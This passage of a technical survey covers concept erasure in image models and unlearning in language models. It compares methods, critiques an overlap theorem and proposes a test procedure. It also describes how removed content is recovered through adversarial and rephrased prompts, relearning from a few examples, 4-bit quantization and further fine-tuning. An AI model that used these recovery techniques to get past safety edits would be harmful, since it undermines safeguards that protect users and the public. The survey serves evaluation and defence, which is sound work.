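| RECE | Closed-form edit | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| ESD | Training | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| SalUn | Training | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| EraseDiff | Training | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | Training | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| TRuST | Training | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
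| AdvUnlearn | Adversarial training | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | Adversarial training | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SEOT | Change during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| SAeUron | Change during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | Change during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SAFREE | Change during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |

No method averaged both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours. TRuST came closest. Of the methods in the table, only TRuST, CPE and SAFREE were designed to protect other concepts.

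A method's family is a poor guide to its result. UCE and RECE use nearly the same formula, but RECE removed far more and kept far fewer neighbours. SLD and SEOT both act during generation and leave the weights unchanged. SLD leaked the target in 0.5 per cent of indirect pictures and kept 58.8 per cent of the neighbours, while SEOT leaked it in 24.5 per cent and kept 85.1 per cent. How strongly and broadly a method changes the model's response seems to matter more than its family.

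A method's strength depends partly on its settings, and the table shows only one setting for each method. UCE ran without any preserved concepts, and ESD ran for 200 steps rather than the 1,000 its developers used. Other settings would change both methods' scores, perhaps by a lot. The averages also hide large differences between targets. Across the five targets, the standard deviation is 18 points for UCE's erasure score and 25 for its neighbour score. STEREO's erasure figure of 99.8 looks like an error, since its results for the five targets average 98.5, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.

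Leakage figures can mislead unless the developer also runs the indirect prompts on the original model. The original model drew a cat for 96 per cent of the indirect cat prompts but a castle for only 9.5 per cent of the indirect castle prompts. After ESD, the rates were 38 and 6.5 per cent. ESD had therefore cut the cat rate by about 60 per cent and the castle rate by only about a third, even though the remaining cat rate was much higher. In another test, on butterflies, the rate rose from 12.2 to 28.9 per cent after ESD.

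### The overlap coefficient

Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlap between concepts inside the model. For each prompt, they record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through generation, and average it over the picture to get one vector. The vectors of all prompts that produce a horse form the horse's region, which they widen by a distance $\rho$. The overlap coefficient is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

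$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

where $R_u$ is the widened region of the target and $R_c$ that of another concept.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly in so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate the overlap from 50 prompts for each concept. They find the fraction of the target's vectors that are no further from a neighbour's vector than the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. The estimate is 0.89 for dog, 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle. The vectors for "mare" alone cover 78 per cent of the horse's, those for "donkey" 41 per cent and those for "mule" 22 per cent.

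The theorem connects $\kappa$ to the least damage that removal can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far the edit moves the vectors of prompts for other concepts, on average. Then

$$\gamma\ge\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $L$ is the most that the chance of drawing the target can change when a vector moves by one unit. If the bound is right, perfect removal with no movement elsewhere is impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero.

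The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. Removal lowers its chance of producing one from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, so its vector must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, or about 5.5 units with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the researchers' measured $L$ of 0.174. The next step is the claim that other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the horse's region, so at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts must move just as far. Multiplying this share by the distance gives the bound.

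### Gaps in the proof

The step from volume to prompts does not follow, because $\kappa$ is the share of the horse's region that other concepts occupy, while the proof requires the share of the other concepts' prompts that land in that region. Suppose the horse's region has a volume of 1, other concepts occupy 0.8 of it, and the regions of all the other concepts together have a volume of 100. Then $\kappa$ is 0.8, but if prompts fall evenly over those regions, only 0.8 per cent land in the shared part. Wang and colleagues state that they assume the larger share and say that sampling prompts evenly would justify it, but in this example doing so gives a share a hundred times smaller. The gap narrows if the average covers only close neighbours, as it does in their experiments.

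The proof also wrongly requires a donkey prompt's vector to move if it lies near a horse prompt's. The donkey prompt never produced a horse, so removing horses is no reason to change its vector, and the assumption about $L$ gives no reason either. If a horse prompt and a donkey prompt lie within $\rho$ of each other, and their chances of showing a horse are 1 and 0, then $L\rho$ must be at least 1. So $\rho$ is at least as large as the movement $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, and the donkey prompt's vector can stay where it is.

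A third weakness is that the researchers measured $L$ by changing prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one. An edit can change how later layers use a vector even when the vector itself barely changes. They accept that $L$ has to account for such changes, but a larger $L$ makes the bound weaker.

If a share $q$ of the prompts for other concepts produce pictures that contain the target, the pictures for those prompts must change. A narrower bound therefore still holds, with $q$ in place of $\kappa$. It covers a prompt for a beagle when the target is "dog", since a beagle is a dog. For donkeys when the target is "horse", the better evidence is experimental. Six methods for removing "horse" all moved the vectors for pony, donkey and deer further than those for castle and car. For example, TRuST moved the vectors for horse by 15.8 units on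 average, those for related concepts by 8.8 and those for unrelated concepts by 3.1.

### Does damage grow with overlap?

If overlap causes the damage, erasing targets with a higher $\kappa$ should damage their neighbours more. The table compares STEREO and ESD. It gives two estimates of $\kappa$ because the researchers measured how far neighbours moved in a later U-Net block than the one they used for their main estimate.

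| Target | κ, middle block | κ, later block | Movement of neighbours, STEREO | Neighbours kept, STEREO | Neighbours kept, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.39 | 75.9 | 32.0 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 0.36 | 234.2 | 27.6 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.61 | 233.4 | 14.7 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 0.91 | 240.9 | 13.8 | 58.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.76 | 257.0 | 1.8 | 93.5 |

STEREO fits the prediction well, as it kept fewer neighbours in each successive row of the table. ESD does not fit, because it kept the most neighbours for dog, the target with the highest overlap, although it also removed only 75 per cent of the dogs.

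Wang and colleagues offer a more exact test. If STEREO works right at the bound, $\kappa$ divided by the movement of the neighbours should be about the same for every target, and they find that it varies by only 7.8 per cent. But they take $\kappa$ from the middle block and the movement from the later one. When both come from the later block, the ratio for castle is more than three times the ratio for cat, so the close agreement depends on mixing layers. The estimate also changes during generation; for castle, it falls from 0.77 at step 10 of 50 to 0.27 at step 25. The order of the targets is more stable than the numbers, and the researchers base their claims on it.

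They added five targets to fill the gap between castle and the animals. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept fell steadily as overlap rose, from 65.0 per cent for snake (overlap 0.37) through fish, tree and butterfly to 58.8 per cent for car (0.83). This matches the predicted direction, but the six-point drop is small compared with the differences between methods.

On Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers tested only ESD, on three targets. It kept 90.9 per cent of the neighbours for cat, 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog, again in order of overlap. Castle's overlap estimate on this model was 0.72, so an estimate from one model is a poor guide to another. The overlap measure did not work on FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layer to record. The substitute the researchers tried gave nearly complete overlap even for an airplane and a teapot. ESD still clearly damaged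 related concepts on FLUX, keeping only 35.6 to 40.5 per cent of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, but more than 95 per cent of the unrelated concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD had kept 93.5 per cent of dog's neighbours at almost the same erasure score.

### Whether a beagle is a neighbour or a leak

The neighbours in the test for "dog" are all dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. If the developer promised to remove dogs, STEREO's 1.8 per cent is close to a perfect result. In the detailed results, only three combinations of method and target scored above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours. One of them is ESD on "snake", where the edited model no longer drew snakes for the word "snake" but still drew them for neighbours such as cobra, python and rattlesnake.

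In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and count every kind that survives erasure as a failure. They arranged 79 everyday objects in eleven groups, such as vehicles and furniture. They then wrote prompts for each object using every combination of three optional sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car", which made 5,056 prompts. They tested six methods on Stable Diffusion with four pictures per prompt, and checked the pictures with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

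Removing a group by its name usually had little effect on its members. After the removal of "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced them in 91.6 to 95.4 per cent of cases, depending on the method, compared with 95.7 per cent before. A prompt for a bicycle doesn't contain the word "vehicle", so the edit barely changes the result. In seven of the eleven groups, members still appeared in more than 80 per cent of cases with all six methods. The rates were lowest for kitchen and indoor objects, at roughly 57 to 66 per cent.

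The next table gives Saha and colleagues' results with CLIP as the judge. "Variants" are prompts for the removed concept, with or without added attributes, and lower figures are better. Figures for "Other concepts" should stay high. The last column concerns attributes that move to another object. The SPM method adds a small adapter to the model.

| Model | Variants still drawn (%) | Other concepts drawn (%) | Attribute on the other object (%) |
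|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

An edited model that no longer drew "a bird" would still draw a red bird. Edited models most often still drew the variants furthest from the target's plain name. The edits also did the most damage to the other concepts closest to the target. For example, after the removal of "blue couch", all six models failed to draw a blue chair.

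The damage to other concepts is much greater here than in the comparison of thirteen methods, where UCE kept 99.3 per cent of unrelated concepts. Part of the reason must be that this column mixes related concepts with unrelated ones. The prompts are also more demanding, and a model that can still draw a chair may fail to draw a small red metallic one. A test with plain one-word prompts probably understates the damage.

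### Attributes that move and attention that spreads

For the last column, Saha and colleagues removed "couch", prompted the model with two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant, and checked whether it drew the plant blue. The original model made this kind of mistake in 35.0 per cent of cases, and removal added between 17 and 26 percentage points. In one example, removing "bench" shifted the attention for the word "wooden" from the bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

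The edit removes the noun's effect but leaves the adjective in the prompt, so the adjective's values still affect the picture, most likely by changing the remaining object. If that is the whole explanation, a model that had never seen a couch might make the same mistake. Giving the original model a prompt with an invented noun, such as "a blue florp and a potted plant", would show how much of the effect comes from removal itself. Whatever the cause, the remaining object is drawn incorrectly, and testing only for the couch will not reveal this.

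The researchers also looked at the attention maps for the target's name. In an ordinary model, a word's attention concentrates on its object if the object is in the picture and scatters if it isn't. After unlearning, this pattern reversed. Attention to the target's name was scattered over the background when removal failed and the object still appeared, and concentrated when removal succeeded. Across the six methods, more scattered attention correlated with more failures. UCE and SPM had the most scattered attention, while RECE had little scatter and the lowest share of surviving variants.

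One possible reason is that successful removal redirects the word to another object, as when "gas pump" came to attend to a truck in the SPARE experiment. A scattered map could mean that the edit has disconnected the name from the object, but that other words or the half-finished picture still bring the object back. Six methods are too few to establish this, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations. A scattered map gives a developer reason to generate more pictures from that prompt, but it isn't a test result in itself.

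Saha and colleagues found that removing the variants of a concept one after another worked better than removing them together. When they removed all 63 variants of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches. Removing them in sequence stopped most of the models from drawing couches, although RECE and MACE still produced something like one. They did not test whether removing variants in sequence did more harm elsewhere, but this is likely because damage builds up over many UCE edits.

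### When the detector is wrong

All these scores depend on a classifier, a program that identifies what is in a picture. For the thirteen-method comparison, Wang and colleagues checked their classifier on 500 pictures, and it recognised 97 per cent of the targets. But the check only tested whether it could tell the five targets apart, such as a horse from a castle. The neighbour scores depend on harder distinctions, such as telling a mare from a stallion.

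*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual detectors on pictures with known content. NudeNet, the standard nudity detector, was almost never wrong when it flagged a generated picture, but it found only 57 per cent of the generated nudes. Q16, a classifier for harmful pictures, found 6 per cent. A standard object recogniser found 76 per cent of the churches and 70 per cent of the parachutes. Papers on ESD and RECE used NudeNet, so their counts of remaining nudity are probably too low. Their rankings may still hold if NudeNet misses a similar share of each model's nudes, but we can't assume it does when the models distort bodies in different ways.

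CLIP scores were no more reliable for nudity and Van Gogh's style, because the scores of pictures with and without the target overlapped heavily. Using CLIP to choose between two descriptions, such as "church" and "bird", worked almost perfectly for objects but poorly for nudity and style. The researchers trained a new classifier on both generated and real pictures, and it detected about 99 per cent of the generated nudes and Van Gogh imitations. But the generated pictures used to train and test it came from the original model, and an edited model's pictures may look different.

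Liu and colleagues used this classifier and several other measures to compare ten methods for removing nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. They scored each method on removal, preservation of other content, picture quality, resistance to adversarial prompts, and efficiency.

Most methods removed nudity and parachutes well but had trouble with churches, which ESD's developers had also found hard to remove. Picture quality was worst when the target was Van Gogh's style, and adversarial prompts brought that style back especially often. Forget-Me-Not and SPM removed little, especially when the target was churches. AdvUnlearn removed concepts most evenly across the four tasks and resisted attacks best except on style, but it took about seven hours, compared with 45 seconds for UCE.

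Preservation was poor almost everywhere. The researchers checked whether other concepts survived and whether the model still followed the rest of the prompt. After nudity is removed, a request for a naked person on a beach should produce a clothed person on a beach. When nudity was removed with Receler, a method that trains a small added module, up to 38.6 per cent of the pictures contained no person at all. These pictures would pass as successes in a test that only detects nudity.

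The methods that preserved churches and parachutes best were Forget-Me-Not and SPM, the two that had removed least.

### A test procedure

The developer can start with the written specification, because it determines which pictures count as failures. *Erasing More Than Intended?* treats "kitten" and "tabby" as part of the target when removing "cat", and uses tigers and cheetahs to look for damage. The comparison by Wang and colleagues treats "kitten" as a neighbour to keep. Either choice is reasonable, but the same model can pass under one and fail under the other. A developer who has promised to remove every kind of horse might use prompts like these.

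| Prompts | Examples | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Names and synonyms | "a horse in a field", "a steed" | Pictures with a horse |
| Kinds and variants | "a stallion", "a small brown horse" | Pictures with a horse |
| Indirect | "a jockey on a racetrack", "a saddle and a stable" | Pictures with a horse, beside the original model's rate |
| Neighbours | "a donkey", "a zebra" | Recognisable pictures, as a share of the original's |
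| Unrelated | "a teapot", "an oboe" | Recognisable pictures, as a share of the original's |
| Mixed | "a white horse and a sofa" | Whether the sofa is there, and whether it has turned white |

Captions from the training data are a better source of indirect prompts than ones the developer invents. Neighbouring concepts can come from a taxonomy or a language model, as in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, or from distances between activations. The overlap estimate is useful for finding neighbours by distance, whether or not the theorem holds. Some unrelated concepts are also worth testing every time. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that damage usually stays close to the target, but that images of "bell cote" and "oboe" got worse whichever concept the researchers removed. If users write in several languages, the concept names need translating too. *Holistic Unlearning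 Benchmark* (2024) includes multilingual prompts in its tests of 33 concepts, and no method was best on every measure.

The developer should run every prompt through both the original and the edited model with the same random seeds. Before trusting a detector, the developer should label a sample of the edited model's pictures by hand to see how many targets the detector misses. With 100 pictures, a rate near 80 per cent is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the gap between UCE's 80.6 and ESD's 80.7 is too small to show a real difference.

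Each target should have its own results for four things: erasure, leakage, how well the model keeps neighbouring concepts, and how well it keeps unrelated ones. It is best to report these at several strengths of the same method, since readers can't tell from one setting whether a better compromise was available. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers nine shared measures and a public leaderboard that records each method's settings, which makes it easier to compare results with other people's.

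A high erasure score with poor preservation may mean only that the model is broken. After STEREO was applied, the model drew no horses, but it also kept just 27 per cent of the unrelated concepts in that test, so part of the success on horses came from general damage. If the unrelated concepts are intact and only related ones are lost, the removal was too broad, and the developer can try a weaker setting or add the lost concepts to the retain set.

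When a method preserves other concepts well but erases the target weakly, it usually did little to the model. When the results for erasure, neighbours and unrelated concepts all look good, the next tests to examine are the indirect prompts and the variants, because a model that no longer responds to the concept's name but can still generate the concept will pass all the others.

A model that does well on every row may still retain the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took edited models that no longer drew their target objects and added signals from the original model to their internal activations. The edited models then drew many of the objects again, with no change to their weights or prompts.

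## Checking whether removed content can come back

An image model that no longer responds to the word "horse" may still draw a horse when a prompt mentions a jockey, and a language model can have similar gaps. A developer can look for these gaps by trying different prompts or by changing the model. Different prompts show what an ordinary user might get out of a chatbot. Testing changes to the model matters when other people can download the weights, or when the developer compresses the model or trains it further before release.

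### Changing the question

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors, then tried six unlearning methods. Two work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Both had a forget quality of 0.006 or lower with 20 authors to remove, so the researchers did not test them further. Of the four that change the weights, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (which also rewards a plausible alternative answer) use output losses, while RMU uses an internal loss that scrambles hidden states.

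The recovery test used 40 questions and models from which two authors had been removed. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles for each question and revised the ones that failed. A third model, the judge, scored how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery (%) | Range over the eight styles (%) |
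|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5–87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0–85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0–90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0–95.0 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 | – |

Simple prompts could recover removed content. Direct requests for the full answer succeeded in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases, and multiple-choice questions recovered the least with every method.

A model can have a forget quality of 0.999 and still have a recovery rate of 74.7 per cent. This is possible because forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of fixed answers, not from the text the model writes, and because it is a weak test when there are only 40 questions.

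The recovery rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. Two of those were fluent inventions the judge had counted as recoveries, including a false account of what an author's parents did for a living. A retrained model gives answers like that too, but Gupta and colleagues don't report a recovery rate for a retrained model. Their main example is also weak. The SimNPO model said an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Other replies can't be guesses. For example, the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing.

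The study shows that all the usual tests missed some supposedly removed facts, but not how many. It covers one small model and two invented people. The same four models leaked in only 3 per cent of cases when the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, but they detected those leaks by counting word overlap with the right answer. If the right answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would have shared almost no words with them.

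A model can also stop stating a fact but still supply the facts needed to infer it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, collect the related facts that an unlearned model still holds, record its confidence in each, and have a stronger language model judge whether the removed fact follows from them. They found that the usual tests overestimate how much unlearning removes. But the judge makes the inference, so a positive result doesn't mean that the unlearned model would. A model retrained without the removed content might also hold the same related facts.

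### Why a small change to the weights can be enough

Unlearning usually leaves a model's weights close to where they started. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that the main benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Meta trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 at up to 0.0003. Small steps and a retain loss protect the rest of the model, but they also mean that a later change needs to move the weights only slightly to undo the removal.

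Further training also pushes hardest on the correct tokens that unlearning has made least likely. The push on a correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is almost at full strength if unlearning has reduced $p$ to one in a thousand. Training on a few answers can also make the others more likely, since they share the same weights.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) adds that a modest change near the output layer can ruin a model's token probabilities while leaving its internal features almost intact. This kind of forgetting is easy to reverse. If the features themselves have changed a lot, recovery is difficult or impossible, but scores based on token probabilities can be similar in both cases.

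### Relearning from a few examples

Yin and colleagues tested relearning on the 14 methods whose margins they had measured. After each method had removed 20 TOFU authors from the one-billion-weight model, they trained a small LoRA adapter on 20 of the 400 forget questions and tested the model on other forget questions. The table gives word overlap with the right answers after relearning, with and without their repair, Margin Calibration. This repair pushes the right tokens' margins down towards those of a retrained model.

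| Method | Overlap after relearning | With Margin Calibration | Utility with Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.109 |
| NPO | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| SimNPO | 0.458 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| RMU | 0.471 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| UNDIAL | 0.381 | 0.282 | 0.207 |
| Average of 14 methods | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Their proposed cause is the margin cliff. Let $\Delta$ be the unlearned model's margin minus the retrained reference's. They prove a bound of the form

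$$\Delta_{\text{after}}\le\Delta_{\text{before}}+B$$

where $B$ grows with the number and size of the attacker's training steps. If $\Delta$ starts far below zero, a short attack can't bring it back above zero. Nearly all the unlearned models started above zero, so the attacker had no such gap to close. Across the methods, a higher $\Delta$ went with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in the smallest model and 0.78 in the largest. There are exceptions: UNDIAL stopped further above the reference than SimNPO did but recovered less.

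The bound is loose, by a factor of ten or more in the measured attacks, so the case for the margin account depends on the correlation. Damage to the model could produce the same correlation, since a badly damaged model has low margins and also relearns poorly. RMU with Margin Calibration is an extreme case, with almost no relearning but zero utility.

The overlap of 0.41 should also be compared with a retrained model's score. The retrained Llama-2-7B that Lu and colleagues tested scored 0.381 on the removed authors without any relearning. That model was larger, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a retrained model given the same 20 examples might well reach a similar score. On news articles, the attack left average overlap at only 0.053 even without the repair. The experiments show that Margin Calibration makes relearning harder, but they are much weaker evidence of how much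 knowledge remained hidden in the other models.

The result of a relearning test also depends on the training data. *RepSelect* (2026) tested relearning on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, using either text on the removed subject or 282 harmless documents, some on general biology and some on unrelated topics. For every unlearning method it tested, training on the removed subject was at least as strong as any other attack. With the paper's own unlearning method, the harmless documents raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 points. A developer with time for only one relearning test should therefore use data on the removed subject.

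### Compression

Companies often compress a language model before running it by storing each weight in eight or four bits instead of sixteen, a step called quantization. *DurableUn* (2026) warns that a regulator may therefore audit the 16-bit model while the public uses the 4-bit one.

In the simplest scheme, each weight $w$ becomes the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

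where $N$ is the number of bits. In an example that Zhang and colleagues give, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values become 0 with four bits, but they stay different with eight.

They compressed models that had unlearned the MUSE news articles. The figures below show how much of the original wording the models reproduced.

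| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| NPO with KL | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 |

When compressed to four bits, three of the unlearned models reproduced almost as much as the compressed original. The model unlearned by gradient ascent alone still reproduced nothing, because the unlearning had already destroyed it. Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain loss kept 21 per cent of the removed knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after. In the one case they work through, the percentage after compression is relative to the compressed original, which had itself lost much of what it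 had memorised. The rise would be smaller, but still large, if they had compared everything with the uncompressed original.

The result also occurs with other code and with unlearning that doesn't rely on output losses. The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports the probability that three unlearned models gave to removed answers. Four-bit compression raised it from 0.067 to 0.649 with RMU and from 0.028 to 0.672 with gradient difference, but only from 0.088 to 0.210 with SimNPO. The original model gave these answers a probability of 0.992. Eight-bit compression had almost no effect on any of the three unlearned models.

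The explanation needs more care. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) both repeat the argument that rounding erases small changes. For a single weight it usually does. But suppose unlearning adds $\delta$ to many weights that lie at random places between the rounding boundaries. A share $\delta/s$ of them will cross a boundary, and each of those moves by a whole step, so the average change after rounding is

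$$\frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s=\delta$$

For instance, with a step of 25 and a change of 2, 8 per cent of the weights move by 25 and the rest stay the same. This preserves the total effect but adds some noise.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, use this argument to look for another cause, and find one in how the unlearning software stores weights during training. In the usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.1 the gap is about 0.0005. A training step of 0.00001 is far less than half of that, so rounding returns the weight to its old value, however many steps the developer takes. At that step size, only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move. Some 4-bit formats round all weights this close to zero to zero or a value very near it, so compressing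 the model to one of these formats removes most of what unlearning changed.

Five of the seven public codebases they examined store weights this way by default on a single GPU. The one behind the 2024 result left 83 per cent of the weights unchanged. Yuan and Yuan repeated the news experiment and changed only the rounding during training. Each weight was rounded up or down at random, with the odds set so that the result was correct on average. After 4-bit compression, the score for reproducing the original wording was 0.09 with random rounding, compared with 30.2 with ordinary rounding. Those models had unlearned far too much, which might have hidden a recovery, so they also tested models whose training was stopped earlier. In these, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with random rounding.

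This is strong evidence about the cause because so little else changed. The main experiment covers one model and one set of articles, with three runs of each version, although smaller checks on other models gave mostly similar results. Random rounding also makes each training step more effective, so the developer may have to lower the learning rate to avoid damaging the model. Some text still came back with the coarsest 4-bit formats. Before blaming the unlearning loss, a developer can check what fraction of the trained weights changed at all.

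Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by applying a higher learning rate only to the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. On the Harry Potter books, this reduced the 4-bit score for NPO with retain training from 66.0 to 0.0, but the version with gradient ascent lost nearly all its ability to answer general factual questions. The low-rank adaptation paper proposes training adapters instead of all the weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose unlearning mostly survives compression. On the news articles, compression raised its score for original wording by 4.7 points to 5.8 and its knowledge score by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the compressed retrained model's 35.4.

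### Image models after harmless training

People often train a downloaded image model further, for example to add a particular pet or drawing style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (*Unstable Unlearning*, 2024) tested whether this brings back removed concepts that the new pictures don't contain. They removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained the model on pictures of other celebrities, and measured how often a face detector recognised the removed ones. They ran similar tests on three kinds of object and on unsafe content. The figures are the percentages of pictures showing the removed content before and after the extra training.

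| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

For the celebrities, recovery after training on pictures of other actors is better evidence of hidden knowledge than relearning from the forget set. Those pictures can't teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like, so his face must have survived in the weights. Faces came back after very little training, with 20 steps being enough for MACE with ten removed celebrities.

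UCE hardly changed, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect this is because it maps the target's name directly to a more general concept. The location of the edit can't be the whole reason, since ESD also trained cross-attention weights in these tests. UCE's stability helps little with unsafe content, because UCE had failed to remove most of it. After the extra training, a prompt for a kept concept can also produce a removed one. In one example, a model edited with MACE generated a car when the prompt was for an airplane. UCE had the same weakness in at least one of the object tests.

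They also analyse a simplified model that predicts the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. Unlearning sets the output of $W$ to zero along the concept's directions. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto those directions, the gradient of the ordinary training error there works out as

$$-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ measures how much noise the picture contains. Training pictures contain noise in every direction, so ordinary training pushes the zeroed weights away from zero. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the removed concept. But this gradient depends on the noise and not on what the pictures show. It explains why the zeros don't last, but not why a particular actor's face comes back.

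Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, compared methods after even less related training. They removed "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then used three common techniques to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four pictures. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a gun, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts that an attacker had optimised. The figures after training are ranges across the three techniques.

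| Method | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Optimised, before | Optimised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 6–24 | 20 | 46–60 |
| UCE | 8 | 10–14 | 36 | 42–56 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 28–32 | 64 | 56–70 |
| SHACE | 0 | 2–6 | 10 | 16–22 |

Optimised prompts changed the results for the two attention edits, UCE and Forget-Me-Not, less than those for ESD, but the attention edits had worse results to begin with. With these prompts, UCE was about as vulnerable as ESD.

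To develop their own method, SHACE, Li and colleagues first trained ordinary models on unrelated pictures and identified the attention heads whose output changed least. SHACE leaves 30 of these stable heads untouched while it removes the concept with a loss like ESD's, on the theory that later training tends to restore such heads to their original behaviour. Without this protection, the rate for ordinary prompts rose from 0 to 34 per cent after one of the techniques. Protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, kept the rate at 4 per cent. Choosing stable heads made a difference only for optimised prompts, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time when those heads were protected and about 40 per cent with the other choices. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting which weights may change.

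### Hidden or deleted

If removed content returns after a change that could not have taught it to the model, the model still held it. For example, if the model produced the bank customer's income again after compression, the income would only have been hidden. If the change could have taught the content, the developer needs to compare the model with one that never saw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored erased image concepts by training on pictures of those concepts and takes this as a sign that the unlearning methods only suppress them. But a model that had never seen a concept would also learn something from such pictures, so the useful measure is how much faster or better the unlearned model learns the concept than that model does.

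The best control is a retrained model put through the same test. If $R$ is the recovery score before the change and $R'$ the score after it, the part that the control doesn't explain is

$$(R'_{\text{unlearned}}-R_{\text{unlearned}})-(R'_{\text{retrained}}-R_{\text{retrained}})$$

For NPO with retain training on the news articles, the score for original wording rose by 32.9 points after 4-bit compression, while the retrained model's score fell by 2.3. Compression alone can't explain this 35.2-point difference.

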